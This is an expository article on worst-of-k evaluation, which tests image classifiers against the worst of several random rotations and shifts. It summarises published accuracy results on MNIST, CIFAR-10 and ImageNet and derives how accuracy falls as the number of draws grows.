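# Worst-of-k evaluation: testing a model on the worst of a few random transformations

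## What is worst-of-k evaluation?

Worst-of-k evaluation measures how well a machine-learning model copes with small changes to its inputs that would not mislead a person. The tester makes k randomly changed versions of an input (ten, say) and gives the model credit only if it gets the worst of them right. The method developed in work on image classifiers, where the changes were small rotations and shifts.

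A classifier takes an image and returns one label, such as "dog" or "airplane", from a fixed list. A neural network does this by assigning a probability to every label and returning the most probable one. Natural accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that it labels correctly. The loss is a finer measure of performance. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. Cross-entropy is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training lowers the loss, and someone looking for failures tries to raise it.

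The tester also needs a transformation family, meaning the set of allowed changes together with their ranges. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, aim for changes that "do not affect the labeling by a human". For rotations and shifts, three numbers pick out one member of the family: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, rotate the image around its centre and then shift it, so that the pixel at position (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to the position (u′, v′) given by

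$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

With θ = 30° and a horizontal shift of 3, a pixel at (10, 0) moves to about (11.7, 5). This position falls between pixels, so the software blends neighbouring pixels (bilinear interpolation). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, a little under 10% of the image's width.

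### Average case and worst case

Once the family is fixed, there are two obvious things to measure. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, write both as formulas. With f for the model, ℓ for the loss, T(x; φ) for the image x after the transformation with settings φ, and the outer expectation E running over images x with true labels y, they come to

$$\text{average case: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim P}\big[\ell(f(T(x;\varphi)),y)\big] \qquad \text{worst case: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\max_{\varphi\in\Phi}\,\ell(f(T(x;\varphi)),y)$$

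The average case depends on a sampling distribution P over the settings, while the worst case depends only on the set Φ of allowed settings, because a maximum doesn't depend on how likely each setting is. If one counts right and wrong answers instead of averaging losses, the average case becomes random accuracy, which is the share of images the model gets right when each image gets one random transformation from the family. For the worst case, testers usually try every point on a fine grid over the three parameters. Grid accuracy is the share of images the model gets right at every grid point.

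Rice and colleagues think that people usually want neither the worst case nor the average. The worst case can depend on transformations so rare that random sampling would almost never find them, while the average can hide a small region, still large enough to matter, where the model fails badly. They propose raising the loss to a power q, averaging it over the draws, and taking the q-th root. At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it tends to the maximum. Worst-of-k evaluation also falls between the average and the worst case, but it is adjusted by changing the number of tries, which makes it easier to explain and far easier to compute.

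### The procedure

For a test set of n images, a worst-of-k evaluation runs as follows.

1. For each image, draw k settings independently from the sampling distribution. For rotations and shifts, each setting is a triple (δu, δv, θ).
2. Apply each of the k transformations to the original image, always starting again from the original so that the changes do not pile up.
3. Run the model on the k results and compare its answers with the true label.
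4. Keep the worst result. If the model got any of the k versions wrong, the image scores 0; otherwise it scores 1.
5. Average the scores over the test set.

With C(·) for the model's answer and 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the result is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\prod_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[C(T(x_i;\varphi_{ij}))=y_i\big]$$

If k = 1, the product has a single factor and A₁ is random accuracy. Each further draw multiplies an image's score by 0 or 1, so extra draws can lower the total but never raise it. The size of the drop depends on each image's failure fraction p, the probability that one random draw makes the model wrong. The model is right on all k draws with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows unless p is zero. In the limit, only images with p = 0 still count as correct, which is the same result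 an exhaustive search would give.

Grid accuracy only approximates this limit, because random draws can land between the grid points. The approximation seems to be good for rotations and shifts. Yang and colleagues used a grid of 775 combinations, with 5 values for each of the two shifts and 31 for the angle. When they tried a finer grid of 7,500 on some of their models, accuracy fell only slightly. Even the 775-point grid takes far more computation than sampling. On 10,000 test images, it requires 7.75 million runs of the model, compared with 100,000 for a worst-of-10 evaluation.

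Engstrom and colleagues approximated the worst-of-k figures they published in 2017 rather than using the procedure above. They had already run a full grid of 1,519 points (7 × 7 × 31), so they counted an image as failing worst-of-k if at least 1/k of its grid points fooled the model. At k = 10, an image with a failure fraction of exactly 10% always counts as a failure, though ten random draws would catch it only about 65% of the time. An image at 5% always counts as a pass, even though ten draws would catch it about 40% of the time. The first error overcounts failures and the second undercounts them, so they may roughly cancel over a whole test set.

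### Why it counts as a weak adversary

In this field, an adversary is any procedure that searches for a change that makes the model fail. Engstrom and colleagues describe their worst-of-k adversary as "model-agnostic" and "non-adaptive". Non-adaptive means that the tester could write down all k settings before running the model. Even if the third draw nearly makes the model fail, the fourth is no more likely to be close to it.

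A first-order attack instead follows the gradient of the loss. It starts from a random setting, works out which small adjustment of the angle and shifts would raise the loss fastest, makes that adjustment and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 such steps. Each step builds on the one before, and computing the gradient normally requires access to the model's internals. Worst-of-k needs neither sequential steps nor that access. With the scoring in step 4, it needs only the model's final answers, not its probabilities. *Decision-based attacks*, a documentation page for the attack library Foolbox, includes random rotations and shifts among the attacks that rely only on the model's decision.

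The search is called "weak" here because it uses little information, however often it succeeds. This weakness is also part of its appeal, since a few random tilts and shifts could easily happen to a photograph without an adversary. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the failures they found could easily arise this way.

### Two rules for picking the worst draw

"Worst" can mean two things. Under the any-error rule, used in the procedure above, an image fails if the model misclassifies at least one draw. Under the highest-loss rule, it fails only if the model misclassifies the draw with the highest loss. With only two classes, the rules agree, because a wrong answer then means that the true label has less than half the probability, so every wrong answer has a higher loss than every right one.

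With three classes this breaks down. Suppose the true label is the first, and two draws give these results:

| Draw | Probabilities for the three labels | Model's answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | right | 0.92 |
| B | 0.45, 0.55, 0 | wrong | 0.80 |

On draw A, the model gives the true label a low probability but still classifies the image correctly, because two wrong labels split the rest. On draw B, it gives the true label a higher probability but gets the answer wrong, because one wrong label has all the rest. The highest-loss rule selects draw A and counts the image as correct, while the any-error rule counts it as wrong because of draw B.

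The two rules disagree only when the highest-loss draw is right but another draw is wrong. The highest-loss rule then counts the image as correct and the any-error rule doesn't, so the highest-loss rule never gives a lower accuracy and may make the model look better than it should. With c classes, a right answer gives the true label a probability of at least 1/c, so its loss is at most ln c. This limit is about 1.1 for three classes, 2.3 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand. If the highest loss is above the limit, that draw is wrong and both rules fail the image. The rules can therefore disagree over a wider range of losses when there are more classes.

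Published work uses both rules. For their grid search, Yang and colleagues look for the misclassified version with the largest loss, which amounts to the any-error rule. When they use worst-of-k in training, they take the draw with the highest value of the function they are maximising, which is sensible because training acts on the loss. The code for Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) combines the two rules. It always replaces a correctly classified draw with a misclassified one, and uses the loss only to choose between draws that are both right or both wrong. Because it compares each new loss with a running maximum that includes the correct draws, it does not always end up with the highest-loss error, but the accuracy is the same. The any-error rule is better for evaluation because the score is supposed to be an accuracy.

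### What a report has to state

A worst-of-10 figure is hard to interpret without the ranges of the transformations. MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, the code that accompanies the work of Engstrom and colleagues, limits shifts to 3 pixels along each axis and rotations to 30 degrees, and makes ten random tries. Foolbox's version, which is based on that code according to its documentation, has default limits of −5 to 5 for each shift and for the angle. Running it with those defaults would test larger shifts and much smaller rotations under the same name.

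The sampling distribution matters too, because it determines how often a draw lands where the model fails. Engstrom and colleagues draw each parameter uniformly from its range. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a different choice can affect results, using random pixel noise. It measures probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random change leaves the model's answer correct, which for a single image is 1 − p. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it reports 76% with uniform noise and 62% with Gaussian noise of the same nominal size.

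Tramèr and Boneh's code does not include the unchanged image among the random draws, whereas a grid with an odd number of evenly spaced values per parameter always includes it, at zero shift and zero rotation. When the unchanged image is left out, random accuracy can exceed natural accuracy, as it did for some of the models that Engstrom and colleagues trained on randomly transformed images. A related choice is how to count images that the model gets wrong when they are unchanged. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 unchanged images right, 63 of those 90 stay right on all k draws, and 2 of the other 10 are right on every draw. Accuracy is 65% if only the draws count, 63% if the model must also get the unchanged image right, and 70% (63 of 90) if the ten original errors are excluded.

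Papers differ on whether to count the errors a model already makes on the original images. Zhang and colleagues exclude these errors when they measure probabilistic robustness but include them when they measure accuracy under attack. They report that the code for an earlier method, by Robey and colleagues, included them where they think it should not have. In Zhang and colleagues' tables, one classifier has a natural accuracy of 94.9% and a probabilistic robustness of 97.6% under mild noise. The second figure is higher because it covers only the images the model originally classified correctly. As a share of all images, it comes to about 93%, plus any original errors that the noise corrected.

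Rotating or shifting an image leaves empty areas at its corners and edges that must be filled. Engstrom and colleagues used black pixels in their main experiments and also tried reflecting the image at its border. For their standard CIFAR-10 model, switching from black pixels to reflection raised random accuracy from 61% to 66% but lowered grid accuracy from 8% to 5%, so neither filling was easier on both measures. The MadryLab code can also place the image on a larger black canvas first, so that no part of it leaves the frame. According to Yang and colleagues, such tests showed that lost image content does not explain the drop in accuracy.

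Finally, the transformation must preserve the true label, or an answer that may be right will be counted wrong. Yang and colleagues note that small rotations are safe for one of their datasets, which contains house numbers, because a digit turned by 30 degrees or less is still the same digit. A tight crop, however, can cut out the object. Yang and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how far a test photograph was already tilted when it entered the dataset. If it was tilted by 25 degrees, rotating it by up to 30 more can leave it 55 degrees from upright. They accept this and treat the loss they measure as an upper bound on the loss they want to measure.

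### Where the method came from

Before the term "worst-of-k" existed, *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measured how far an image must be transformed before a classifier changes its answer. Pixels of shift and degrees of rotation have no common unit, so *Manitest* measures distance by how much the image itself changes, adding up the small differences between successive images on the shortest path from the original to its transformed version. The algorithm searches a grid of transformations, working outwards from the unchanged image, and stops at the first one that changes the classifier's answer. The classifier's score is the average of this distance over many images.

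That method searches for the smallest transformation that fools the model, with no preset limit on size. It also counts any change of answer, often called a flip in this field, even if the original answer was wrong. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters, though Fawzi and Frossard considered this tolerable for the few that geometric changes need.

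In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues took the opposite approach. They fixed the ranges of the transformations first, then looked for any failure inside them, initially with gradients and grids. Most grid points did not fool the models, but enough did that a few random guesses should find one. They named the resulting test the worst-of-k adversary. The paper was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019 under a new title, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. That same year, Yang and colleagues used the same search, mostly with ten draws, to train models, which they then tested on a full grid.

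## How much do ten random rotations and shifts lower accuracy?

In the best-known evaluation, testing on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers by 26 percentage points on handwritten digits, 28 on large photographs and 72 on small photographs. These figures come from the 2019 version of the paper by Engstrom and colleagues and apply to the networks of that time.

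The digits are from MNIST, a set of white-on-black images 28 pixels square. The small photographs are from CIFAR-10, and the large ones are from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Engstrom and colleagues used the ImageNet photographs at 299 by 299 pixels. They trained a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole image, for MNIST. For the photographs they used ResNets, deeper convolutional networks that were standard at the time.

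The 2019 version kept the 2017 limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and used the same limits on MNIST. On ImageNet, shifts could reach 24 pixels, about 8% of the image's width. The grid had 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 points, about half as many as in 2017, with neighbouring angles 2 degrees apart. The 2019 text describes worst-of-10 as drawing ten random settings, whereas the earlier version used a grid-based approximation.

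| Standard model | Natural | Random | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, one random rotation and shift lowers accuracy by 32 percentage points. Taking the worst of ten lowers it by 72 points, and the full grid lowers it by 90, so ten draws produce about four fifths of the full grid's drop with about 1% of the computation. They produce 63% of the drop on ImageNet and only 35% on MNIST.

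The datasets differ largely because failures are rarer on some than on others. On MNIST, one random draw lowers accuracy by 5 points and the grid lowers it by 73. If images that the model gets wrong at the start stay wrong, an image that it gets right at first but wrong somewhere on the grid fails on only about 7% of random draws, on average. Ten draws will often miss a failure that rare. The same calculation gives about 28% for ImageNet and 35% for CIFAR-10.

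The 2.8% for CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The earlier comparison of black and reflected borders gives 8% for what appears to be the same model, with the same natural accuracy to two decimal places. Yang and colleagues trained a similar network five times and got an average grid accuracy of 9.5%. All three figures are far below the worst-of-10 accuracy, so the conclusion holds whichever is right. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on two other datasets. On house numbers, natural accuracy was 95.5% and grid accuracy was 18.9%. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, they were 70.2% and 5.1%.

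### Models that look robust on average

The obvious remedy is to show the model transformed images during training. Engstrom and colleagues gave each training example a new random rotation and shift at every step, using the same ranges as in the test. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model is 90.0% accurate on the original images and 90.9% accurate when each image is randomly transformed once, so a single random transformation does not lower its accuracy.

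The same model's accuracy falls to 79.9% on the worst of ten draws and to 58.9% on the worst of the grid. About one image in five fails within ten tries, but a tester who compared only natural and random accuracy would conclude that the model handles these rotations and shifts. Finding such failures is the main reason to run a worst-of-k test. Yang and colleagues obtained nearly the same grid accuracy, 58.3%, with their own randomly augmented networks.

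On ImageNet, random augmentation helped much less. It raised random accuracy from 63.4% to 68.6%, but worst-of-10 accuracy rose only from 47.8% to 50.6% and grid accuracy from 31.4% to 32.9%. It also lowered natural accuracy by ten points, to 66.0%. The standard model is therefore much better on unchanged images, the augmented model is better on randomly transformed ones, and the two are nearly equal on the grid.

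Random augmentation came close to removing the failures only on MNIST, where the augmented model scored 99.4% on random draws, 98.3% on the worst of ten and 95.8% on the grid.

Training with wider ranges, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and correspondingly larger shifts, raised worst-of-10 accuracy by only about half a point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten draws instead of a single draw gives considerably higher accuracy against the grid.

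Random augmentation also makes the ten-draw test less thorough. Ten draws account for 81% of the drop from natural to grid accuracy for the standard CIFAR-10 model but only 32% for the augmented model, presumably because the failures left after training are rarer. The test therefore misses more failures for each one it finds when the worst-of-10 score is 80% than when it is 20%.

### Rotations alone and shifts alone

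Engstrom and colleagues also ran the random and grid tests with rotations alone and with shifts alone. They included models trained without random crops, which are usually part of training on photographs. A random crop cuts a slightly different window from the picture each time, so the object appears in different places.

| Model | Shifts, random | Shifts, grid | Rotations, random | Rotations, grid |
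|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.6% | 89.8% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 88.5% | 66.2% | 75.4% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, no crops | 82.0% | 46.1% | 69.2% | 18.3% |
| ImageNet, standard | 73.2% | 60.4% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet, no crops | 66.8% | 45.2% | 62.8% | 34.2% |

Rotations lower accuracy more than shifts do in every row, perhaps partly because they move some pixels farther. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 30 degrees moves a pixel at the middle of an edge, 16 pixels from the centre, by about 8 pixels, while the largest shift along either axis is 3 pixels.

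The same order appears elsewhere, in people as well as networks. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) briefly showed 89 people images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, and gave two convolutional networks the same task. For both people and networks, changes of position were easiest, rotation in the plane of the image was harder, and rotation in depth, which shows a different side of the object, was hardest. The networks scored close to 100% when only one kind of change was present, but that was average accuracy, and the researchers had fitted the final classifier to images with the same kind of variation.

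Combining rotations and shifts lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. On MNIST, the model correctly classifies 89.8% of images under every shift on the grid and 71.0% under every rotation, so at least 60.8% must pass both tests. Only 26.0% pass when the grid combines rotations and shifts. The model therefore misclassifies at least a third of the images only when they are rotated and shifted together.

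Removing random crops lowered ImageNet's worst-of-10 accuracy from 47.8% to 35.5% and its grid accuracy from 31.4% to 16.5%. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 accuracy fell from 20.1% to 15.0%. Accuracy fell most in the shifts-only grid test, by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet.

But crops are far from complete protection. Yang and colleagues say their standard training recipe includes random shifts of up to 4 pixels, more than the test allows, yet their standard models still did very badly on the grid. The weakness also persists in larger networks. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that moving an image by one pixel could significantly change its internal representation in leading models for about 40% of test images.

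The crops may also help explain why random augmentation did so little on ImageNet. The augmented model's accuracy on the shifts-only grid is 45.7%, 15 points below the standard model's and almost the same as that of the model without crops. Perhaps the random rotations and shifts replaced the usual crops in training instead of being added to them. If so, the comparison is between two kinds of augmentation, and it understates what rotations and shifts would add to standard training.

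### How the failures are spread

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy falls linearly as the rotation grows from 0 to 20 degrees, for all the networks it compares. This decline in average accuracy is roughly what one might expect if a classifier classifies an image correctly up to some angle and misclassifies it beyond that.

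On a single image, however, a model may fail at one angle, be right at a larger one and fail again at a still larger one. For each of 50 random ImageNet images, Engstrom and colleagues marked every angle on the rotation grid at which the model was wrong, and the marks formed scattered patches. They found the same on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Yang and colleagues made similar plots for 100 CIFAR-10 images and several models trained on transformed images. The failing angles were again often in separate patches, more so under some training methods than others.

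Because failures are scattered, a model can be right at −30, 0 and 30 degrees and still be wrong at 14. Checking only the two ends of the range would be enough if failures began at a threshold. Scattered failures are also hard for a first-order attack to find. On all three standard models, the attack found fewer failures than ten random draws did.

Engstrom and colleagues also measured the share of grid points at which the model misclassified each image. They report that most images fail at only a few points, but a significant fraction fail at 20% or more. On MNIST, about 10% of the images that the model originally classified correctly fail at 20% or more of the grid points.

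The first half of that description fits the standard CIFAR-10 model less well. An image with a failure fraction of 5% or less has at least a 60% chance of being classified correctly on all ten draws. Since worst-of-10 accuracy was 20%, at most a third of CIFAR-10 images can have a failure fraction that low. Most of the others fail fairly often under rotation and shift.

### Does the transformation remove the object?

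Rotating a photograph inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners, and shifting it pushes a strip out of view. The models may fail because part of the object is missing, in which case we would learn little from the test about rotation itself.

To check this, Engstrom and colleagues trained new models on images padded with the larger black canvas mentioned earlier. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 accuracy was 25.5% and grid accuracy was 6.6% with the canvas, compared with 20.1% and 2.8% without it. Lost content might therefore explain about 5 points of the 72-point drop from ten draws. The comparison is slightly rough because the models are different, but their natural accuracies are within a point of each other.

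On ImageNet, the canvas lowered worst-of-10 accuracy from 47.8% to 29.5% and grid accuracy from 31.4% to 15.4%. Even shifts alone brought grid accuracy down to 28.0%. Missing content can't be the cause, because shifts on a canvas only move the whole picture.

Results for random augmentation support the same conclusion. A CIFAR-10 model trained with it classifies 58.9% of the images correctly at every point of the original grid, compared with 2.8% for the standard model.

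In that test, without the canvas, the standard model therefore misclassifies at least 56% of the images at one or more grid points, even though enough of the object remains at every grid point for another network of the same design to recognise it. The control is hardly necessary for MNIST, because its digits have a black margin of a few pixels and these transformations cut off little or nothing.

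The borders themselves do seem to affect accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues took a model trained on transformed images with black borders and tested it on images with reflected borders. Random accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 87.7%, but grid accuracy fell from 59.9% to 40.6%. A model trained on both kinds of border had a grid accuracy of 57.0% with black borders and 52.6% with reflected ones. So some of what the first model had learned about rotated images was specific to black borders.

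A photo taken with a tilted camera has no black corners or reflected edges, so the test may overstate how often such a photo would fool these models. It is unclear by how much, because both ways of filling the gaps are artificial.

### Is 30 degrees a small change?

The transformation must not change the image's true label, and for photographs of everyday objects it seems not to. Harris, Dux and colleagues (2008), in *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing*, asked 15 people to name objects in photographs rotated by 0 to 180 degrees. Accuracy did not depend on the angle, but people took 0.67 milliseconds longer per degree, or about 20 milliseconds longer at 30 degrees. However, these were large, clear pictures of single objects, and a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image shows much less detail.

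Yang and colleagues suggest measuring people's reaction times and limiting rotation to the range of angles over which those times stay roughly constant. This is difficult to apply to the results of Harris and colleagues, because reaction time rose linearly from the start. Accuracy never fell, so it doesn't provide a cutoff either. For such objects, 30 degrees is a cautious choice, but the results don't show that the limit should be 30 degrees in particular.

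Digits are the usual counterexample, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. For this reason, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on training image classifiers with few labels, drops rotation from its augmentations for house numbers. It also drops sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed half out of the frame can look like a 3. Neither problem should arise often within the ranges that Engstrom and colleagues used, since digits keep their labels within 30 degrees and a shift of a tenth of the image's width does not hide half a digit. The augmented MNIST model labeled 95.8% of the digits correctly at all 775 grid points, which it could hardly have done if the transformations had made many of them ambiguous.

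Still, the safe range differs from class to class. On MNIST, *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) rotated 6s and 9s by up to 45 degrees either way and all other digits by any angle, then trained a model that learned a separate range for each class. The model recovered the narrow range for 6 and 9. An earlier method that learns one range for all classes learned about 120 degrees, which is far too much for a 6.

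A limit of 30 degrees is within even the narrow range, so using a single limit does no harm on these datasets, but it would on others. On a clock face, for example, 30 degrees is the distance between one hour and the next, so the correct answer changes when the hour hand turns that far.

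## How does accuracy fall as k grows?

Worst-of-k accuracy falls fast over the first few draws, then more and more slowly. Ten draws lowered the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 93% to 20%, and testing the full grid of 775 transformations lowered it only another 17 percentage points. The shape of the curve depends on how the failures are spread over the images. If a few images account for most of the failures, those images fail within the first few draws, and later draws lower accuracy little further.

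### From one image to a test set

The model is right on all k draws of an image with probability (1 − p)^k. For an image with p = 0.1, that probability is 90% for one draw, 35% for ten and 0.5% for fifty.

The expected worst-of-k accuracy is the average of this probability over the images in the test set. With E for that average,

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big], \qquad A_k - A_{k+1} = \mathbb{E}\big[p\,(1-p)^k\big]$$

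The second expression is the share of images that the model gets right on all of the first k draws and wrong on the next one. It can't grow with k, because (1 − p)^k can't, so each extra draw lowers accuracy by at most as much as the one before. The curve levels off at the share of images with p = 0.

### If every image were equally fragile

The simplest guess is that all images have the same failure fraction. Worst-of-k accuracy would then be random accuracy raised to the power k, so random accuracy alone would give the whole curve. Engstrom and colleagues published enough accuracies to test this. They did not make the predictions below, which are calculated from their results.

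| Model | Random accuracy | Worst-of-10 if all images were equally fragile | Worst-of-10, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.2% | 55.2% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.9% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.4% | 1.0% | 47.8% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.4% | 93.7% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.9% | 38.6% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 68.6% | 2.3% | 50.6% |

The guess is wrong for all six models, and on ImageNet it is off by more than 45 points. Images differ in how often they fail, partly because the standard ImageNet model gets 24% of them wrong before any transformation. If those images always stay wrong and all the others share one failure fraction, the predicted accuracy rises to 12%, still far below the actual 48%. So the images that the model initially gets right must also differ greatly in their failure fractions.

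All six errors go in the same direction, and Jensen's inequality explains why. The function (1 − p)^k is convex in p, meaning that it curves upwards, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big] \;\ge\; \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

Suppose a test set has two images. If both have p = 0.1, each survives ten draws with probability 35%. If one has p = 0 and the other p = 0.2, random accuracy is still 90%, but the first image always survives and the second survives 11% of the time, so the average is 55%. The average is higher in the second case because all the failures fall on one image.

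*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the same inequality for AI agents that attempt one task several times. It treats a large gap between the two sides as a warning that something the trials share, such as a common hidden state, is affecting the results. With image transformations, one should expect a gap because the trials share the same image.

### A model with unequal images

Predicting the curve requires a description of how p varies across images. The Beta distribution is a convenient choice. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density at p is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, the density rises steeply toward p = 0, where images almost never fail, and when b is below 1, it rises steeply toward p = 1, where they almost always fail.

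Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^k only changes b to b + k, so the average has an exact formula. With B(a, b) for the constant that makes the density integrate to 1,

$$A_k = \frac{B(a,\,b+k)}{B(a,\,b)} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}$$

Each factor is the chance that an image that has survived i draws will survive the next one. These chances rise towards 1 because the fragile images drop out early, leaving the robust ones. For large k, the product is close to a constant times k^(−a), so a alone determines how steeply the curve falls.

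Random accuracy and worst-of-10 accuracy are just enough to solve for a and b, and the fitted curve then predicts accuracy at any other k. The natural test is k = 775, the number of points in the 2019 grid, because the fit doesn't use grid accuracy. The first three columns of figures below are again calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | a | b | Predicted worst-of-775 | Grid accuracy, measured |
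|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.22 | 3.58 | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.11 | 0.19 | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| MNIST, augmented | 0.005 | 0.76 | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.06 | 0.60 | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 0.13 | 0.28 | 29.2% | 32.9% |

The largest error is 4 points, which is surprisingly good for a two-number fit extrapolated from 10 tries to 775. As a second check, the Beta distribution fitted for the standard MNIST model puts about 9% of all digits at p = 0.2 or above, close to the roughly 10% that Engstrom and colleagues found on the grid among digits the model originally got right.

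The agreement with the grid is still partly luck. Grid points are evenly spaced rather than drawn independently, so they are less likely than random draws to miss a sizeable patch of failures. More of them also lie at the edges of the range. With five values for each shift, 16 of the 25 combinations have at least one shift at its limit. Both features should make a grid somewhat harsher than 775 random draws, yet three of the six models did better on the grid than the fit predicts.

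On ImageNet, the parameters a and b are both well below 1, so most images are either almost always right or almost always wrong when transformed. On MNIST, nearly all digits have a small p and a few have a moderate one. The CIFAR-10 values are the closest to a = b = 1, which would spread p evenly over its whole range.

For the standard CIFAR-10 model, the fitted curve falls from 61% accuracy at one draw to 46% at two, 30% at five, 20% at ten, 13% at twenty and 5% at a hundred. Going from ten draws to twenty doubles the computation and would lower accuracy by about 7 points for this model, 8 or 9 on MNIST, 4 on ImageNet, and only about 3 for the augmented CIFAR-10 model.

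The augmented ImageNet model's lead over the standard one shrinks as k grows, and the two fitted curves meet at about k = 775, but on the actual grid a lead of 1.5 points remains. Whether random augmentation looks useful on ImageNet therefore depends largely on the k that the tester picks.

### Why the tail follows a power law

A quantity that falls like k^(−a) follows a power law, which is much slower than the exponential fall for any single image. On the fitted curves, once k is large, halving the accuracy takes about 3 times as many draws for the standard CIFAR-10 model, 24 times for MNIST and nearly 500 times for ImageNet.

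Language model researchers found the same contrast in reverse. They let a model attempt a problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The average success rate is called pass@k. An unsolved problem corresponds to a surviving image, because in both cases none of the k tries produced the event the tester is looking for. The same mathematics applies, with success on a problem in place of failure on an image.

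*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined language models that attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially as k grew, as the formula requires, but the average over the problems followed a power law. The paper attributes the power law to a small number of very hard problems. At any large k, the problems with a moderate chance of success are already solved, leaving a shrinking group with a tiny chance of success.

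They also proved which distributions produce a power law. If the density of p near zero behaves like C·p^(a−1), the average of (1 − p)^k approaches C·Γ(a)·k^(−a), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Under mild conditions the converse holds as well, so a power law in k implies a density of this form near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write p = z/k, so that (1 − z/k)^k is close to e^(−z) when k is large. Then

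$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\int_0^\infty e^{-z}\, C\Big(\frac{z}{k}\Big)^{a-1} dz \;=\; C\,\Gamma(a)\,k^{-a}$$

Because e^(−z) is tiny when z is large, only images with p of order 1/k or less contribute much. Accuracy at large k therefore depends on how many images have a very small p, and the Beta distribution is one convenient case among many. If p were spread evenly from 0 to 1, accuracy would be exactly 1/(k + 1). If no image had a p below some positive minimum, accuracy would eventually fall exponentially instead of following a power law.

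*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted the Beta model to published curves for language models on mathematics and coding tasks. The exponent was typically about 0.35, between the values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 above. Schaeffer and colleagues report similar curves for language models given repeated random rewordings of requests.

Unlike the two-number fit, Levi's formula includes a ceiling on the share of problems that the model can ever solve. For images, this corresponds to a group with p = 0 exactly. A plain Beta distribution has no such group, so its curve approaches zero as k grows, however slowly. If some images never fail, the true curve levels off and the fitted one eventually falls below it.

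Levi also shows that similarity between successive attempts can produce nearly the same average curve. Making k similar attempts is less effective than making k independent ones, so progress slows even when all the problems are equally hard. In a worst-of-k test, the tester can rule out this explanation because a random number generator picks the transformations independently. On a grid, neighbouring points are only 2 degrees apart and often give the same answer.

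### Estimating the curve from stored draws

A tester who has run k draws per image can calculate worst-of-j accuracy for every j up to k without running more, by noting the draw on which each image first failed. Worst-of-j accuracy is the share of images with no failures in the first j draws.

This uses the draws in only one order. A better estimate uses all possible selections. Suppose the tester has stored n draws for an image and c of them were failures. The estimate of (1 − p)^k is

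$$\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the number of ways to choose k draws without a failure, divided by the number of ways to choose any k draws. It is zero if fewer than k draws succeeded. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any k of the stored draws are themselves k independent draws, so each selection is free of failures with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over selections leaves that expected value unchanged. Averaging the estimate over all the images gives the worst-of-k accuracy of the model.

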